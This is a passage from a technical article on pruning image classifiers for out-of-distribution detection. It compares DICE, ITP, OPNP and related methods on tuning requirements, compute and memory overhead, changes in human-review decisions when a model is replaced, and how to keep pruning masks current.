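Retraining requires the original images, their labels and a training recipe that works. The post hoc methods need much less. ASH needs no training data, and DICE needs only unlabelled ID images. ITP needs labelled images because it computes separate statistics for each class, but 30,000 are far easier to obtain than ImageNet's 1.28 million.

Choosing the settings can be harder than computing the mask. The table compares how three pruning methods search for their settings with how PLUS, the autoencoder-based signal from Shin and Kim, does.

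| Method | Settings to tune | Combinations in the grid | Images standing in for OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLUS | 0 | – | None |
| DICE | 1 | 6 | Gaussian noise |
| ITP | 2 | 200 | Gaussian noise |
| OPNP | 4 | 3,528 | 50,000 photographs |

PLUS uses the same constants for every network and needs only ID images to put its scores on a common scale. Noise is easy to generate and worked surprisingly well for ITP, where the search on noise picked the best of the 30 settings that Xu and Yang later compared on the four older ImageNet test sets. Nearby settings were only a few points worse. With the same fixed mask, changing the per-input threshold from 1.5 to 1 or 2 standard deviations raised FPR95 from 22.5% to about 25%. Noise may not work as well for choosing settings for other networks or other OOD inputs.

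OPNP has the heaviest requirements. Chen and colleagues tuned its four thresholds on 50,000 real OOD images, although they criticise training-based methods for relying on OOD samples that aren't always available. The images came from a larger collection, apparently ImageNet-21K, which includes many plants and scenes like those in the OOD test sets. The search also used 50,000 ID test images. ImageNet's usual test set contains that many, so the tuning and the final evaluation almost certainly shared their ID images. A team without a similar collection is unlikely to reproduce OPNP's results. It could prune only neurons, which leaves two thresholds to set and raised FPR95 by about three points in their tests, but Chen and colleagues tuned those thresholds on the same data.

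These searches take little computation because changing the mask doesn't change the features. A team can store the features of its tuning images and recompute only the last layer for each mask. Even trying all 3,528 OPNP combinations would take less than twice the arithmetic of passing the tuning images through ResNet-50 once.

Sparse training, by contrast, requires another training run for every new combination of settings. MOON, for example, depends on getting three settings right, and trying every combination of three values for each would take 27 runs.

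### Extra work for each image

Pruning the last layer doesn't make a classifier noticeably faster. ResNet-50 needs about 4.1 billion multiplications to process one image, and the last layer accounts for 2.05 million of them, or 0.05%. Deleting 70% of its weights would save at most 0.035% of the total, and only on hardware that can skip the zeros.

DICE adds a little computation because the original layer still has to classify the accepted images. Running the layer a second time adds 0.05% to the network's computation. Storing a second copy of the layer takes about 8 megabytes, compared with about 100 for the whole network. Storing just the mask instead, at one bit per weight, takes a quarter of a megabyte.

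Masks that depend on the image need more careful programming. ITP compares each contribution with its own limit, which a team can calculate in advance from the stored mean and standard deviation. This takes about 2 million multiplications, comparisons and additions per image, which is still less than 0.1% of ResNet-50's arithmetic.

Memory is the bigger problem. An ordinary last layer applies one weight matrix to a whole batch of images, but ITP in effect uses a different matrix for each image. A simple implementation that builds all these matrices would need about 2 gigabytes for a batch of 256 images. A custom routine could avoid this by testing each contribution just before adding it to the logit. Xu and Yang call the overhead of keeping the original layer negligible, but their timing table covers only preprocessing. The delay ITP adds to each prediction depends on the implementation.

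LINe has a similar problem because its masks depend on the predicted class. Storing a last-layer mask for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would take about 256 megabytes, more than twice as much as the network itself. The alternative is to store the importance values and rebuild the mask for each prediction.

Retraining doesn't necessarily produce a detector that needs less compute to run. Generalized ODIN changes the pixels of each image before scoring it, which requires a forward pass, a backward pass and another forward pass. But sparse training can cut compute substantially, which a last-layer mask can't do, if whole neurons are removed or the hardware can skip scattered zeros.

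### What changes when a new model replaces the old one

Many systems act on a classifier's confidence as well as its label. Kim (2026), in *Lottery Tickets Are Not Deployment Tickets*, cites Amazon Rekognition, which can send uncertain content-moderation results to a human reviewer, and a radio-astronomy project that set aside low-confidence detections for review. Both are examples of confidence thresholds in production, but neither is an example of pruning for OOD detection.

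Kim tested what happens when a sparse network takes over from a dense one in such a system. The threshold sends the 10% of images with the lowest confidence to a reviewer and accepts the rest. It stays where it was for the dense network, since the point of a drop-in replacement is to leave the rest of the system alone. These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 80% of the whole network's weights deleted, in percent:

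| Network | Accuracy | Changed labels | Changed accept-or-review decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original dense network | 94.66 | – | – |
| Pruned in stages and fine-tuned | 94.58 | 1.58 | 3.23 |
| Pruned once and fine-tuned | 94.52 | 1.71 | 3.68 |
| Pruned once, reset to its starting weights and retrained | 94.50 | 4.44 | 8.54 |
| RigL | 94.50 | 4.83 | 8.93 |

All four replacements are within 0.2 points of the original accuracy, but the two trained from scratch change more than 8% of the review decisions. If the review rate stays at 10%, someone monitoring only accuracy and reviewer workload would not notice this. At that rate, a change of 8.54% means that about 43% of the images that used to get a human review no longer do, and an equal number of other images replace them.

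Fine-tuning a pruned network isn't reliably safer. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a fine-tuned ConvNeXt-Tiny with half its weights removed changed 11.74% of decisions, even though its accuracy was within 0.02 points of the dense network's. The version reset to its pretrained weights and retrained changed 9.69%.

Kim also proves that such changes can occur even when every label stays the same. For any share of inputs from 0% to 100%, some network gives every input the same label as the original network but changes the accept-or-review decision for that share. The decision depends on confidence, so if the threshold is 0.90 and the confidence in "cat" drops from 0.91 to 0.89, the label stays the same but the image goes to review.

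Kim doesn't attribute all of the changes to sparsity. A dense network retrained from a different random start would probably change many decisions too. Whatever the reason for retraining, a production team that replaces its model has to reset the threshold, check the reviewers' workload and the errors among accepted images, and sometimes get the system approved again. This work takes staff time, and for a ResNet-50 it could easily cost more than the GPU.

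The replacements didn't improve OOD detection either. In a larger comparison at 80% sparsity, all eight kinds of sparse network had an AUROC below the dense network's 86.1%, although the best came within 0.2 points. The OOD images included STL-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10, so the comparison is weak evidence about unfamiliar classes.

Post hoc pruning avoids most of this disruption. If the original last layer still classifies the inputs, all labels and softmax confidences stay the same, and so do any rules based on them.

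However, the OOD detector itself still needs checking. DICE deletes negative weights first, which tends to raise the energy score of every image, so an old energy threshold would accept too many images. In the four-unit example, a threshold of 2.3 accepted the ID image and flagged both OOD images before masking, but accepted all three afterward. Even if a team resets the threshold to accept 95% of ID images, it may flag a different 5% than before, which would change the decision for up to 10% of ID images.

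A team can check a pruning mask on live traffic with little extra computation, because the masked and unmasked scores use the same features. The system can compute both scores and log where they disagree before anyone acts on the new one. If the mask proves harmful, removing it restores the old detector. Testing a retrained network this way would mean running it alongside the original, which would roughly double the computation.

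### Keeping the mask up to date

A mask is specific to one set of weights. If a team retrains the network from a new random start, unit 1 in the new network is unrelated to unit 1 in the old one, so the old mask deletes more or less arbitrary weights. In Sun and Li's tests, deleting weights at random made detection worse than using no mask, so leaving the old mask in place by mistake could do the same.

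The error would also be easy to miss, because accuracy on accepted images comes from the original layer and the usual accuracy monitoring wouldn't reveal it. The simplest protection is to compute the mask as part of releasing a model, which takes minutes or less. After light fine-tuning, most units probably keep their roles and the old mask may still work, but recomputing it takes less work than checking.

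Gupta and colleagues studied the extreme case of a network that keeps learning new classes. They combined 15 ways of updating a network with 14 post hoc detectors on CIFAR-100, and recalibrated the data-dependent detectors after every update. The most reliable scores were MSP, the largest logit, energy and the entropy of the softmax probabilities, none of which needs recalibration. Normalising the logits in the training loss helped DICE and ReAct when the network also retrained on stored old images, but they still did worse than the best simple scores.

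These results may not carry over to ordinary model updates. The best updated network averaged only about 46% accuracy at the end, compared with 70% for a network trained on all the data seen so far. The calibration also used images from the current update, and a rule like DICE's could easily go wrong when its averages cover only the newest classes. Still, a team that updates its classifier every week should check that a mask beats the plain energy score after several updates, not just after the first.

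### When retraining is reasonable, and when it isn't possible

The production argument against retraining is weakest for small models. By the earlier estimate, training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs takes less than an hour, so all eleven rounds of iterative pruning would take less than eleven hours. The new model would still need to be checked, but a small project may have few other systems that depend on it.

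The cost argument for pruning after training is also weak when the team is going to retrain anyway, for example to add new classes. The team then needs a training run and a round of checks whether or not the new network is sparse. Using a method like RigL to make it sparse adds no extra run, so the choice should depend on which network detects OOD inputs better. The same applies if the team wants a sparse network to save memory or time. The team can still add a pruning mask after training.

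Sometimes retraining isn't possible. The company that trained the classifier may not share its data, privacy rules may have required deleting the images, or a contract may fix the weights. The team can still estimate DICE's averages from a modest number of its own ID images. If it has none, it can use ASH or a mask based only on the last layer's weights.

Even post hoc pruning requires access to the model's internals. DICE, OPNP, LINe and ITP need the penultimate features and the last layer's weights, and ASH has to change the features before they reach that layer. If an online service returns only logits, a team can compute the energy score but can't prune. If the service returns only probabilities, the team can't recover the energy score either, and would have to use a score like MSP or ask the provider to run the detector.
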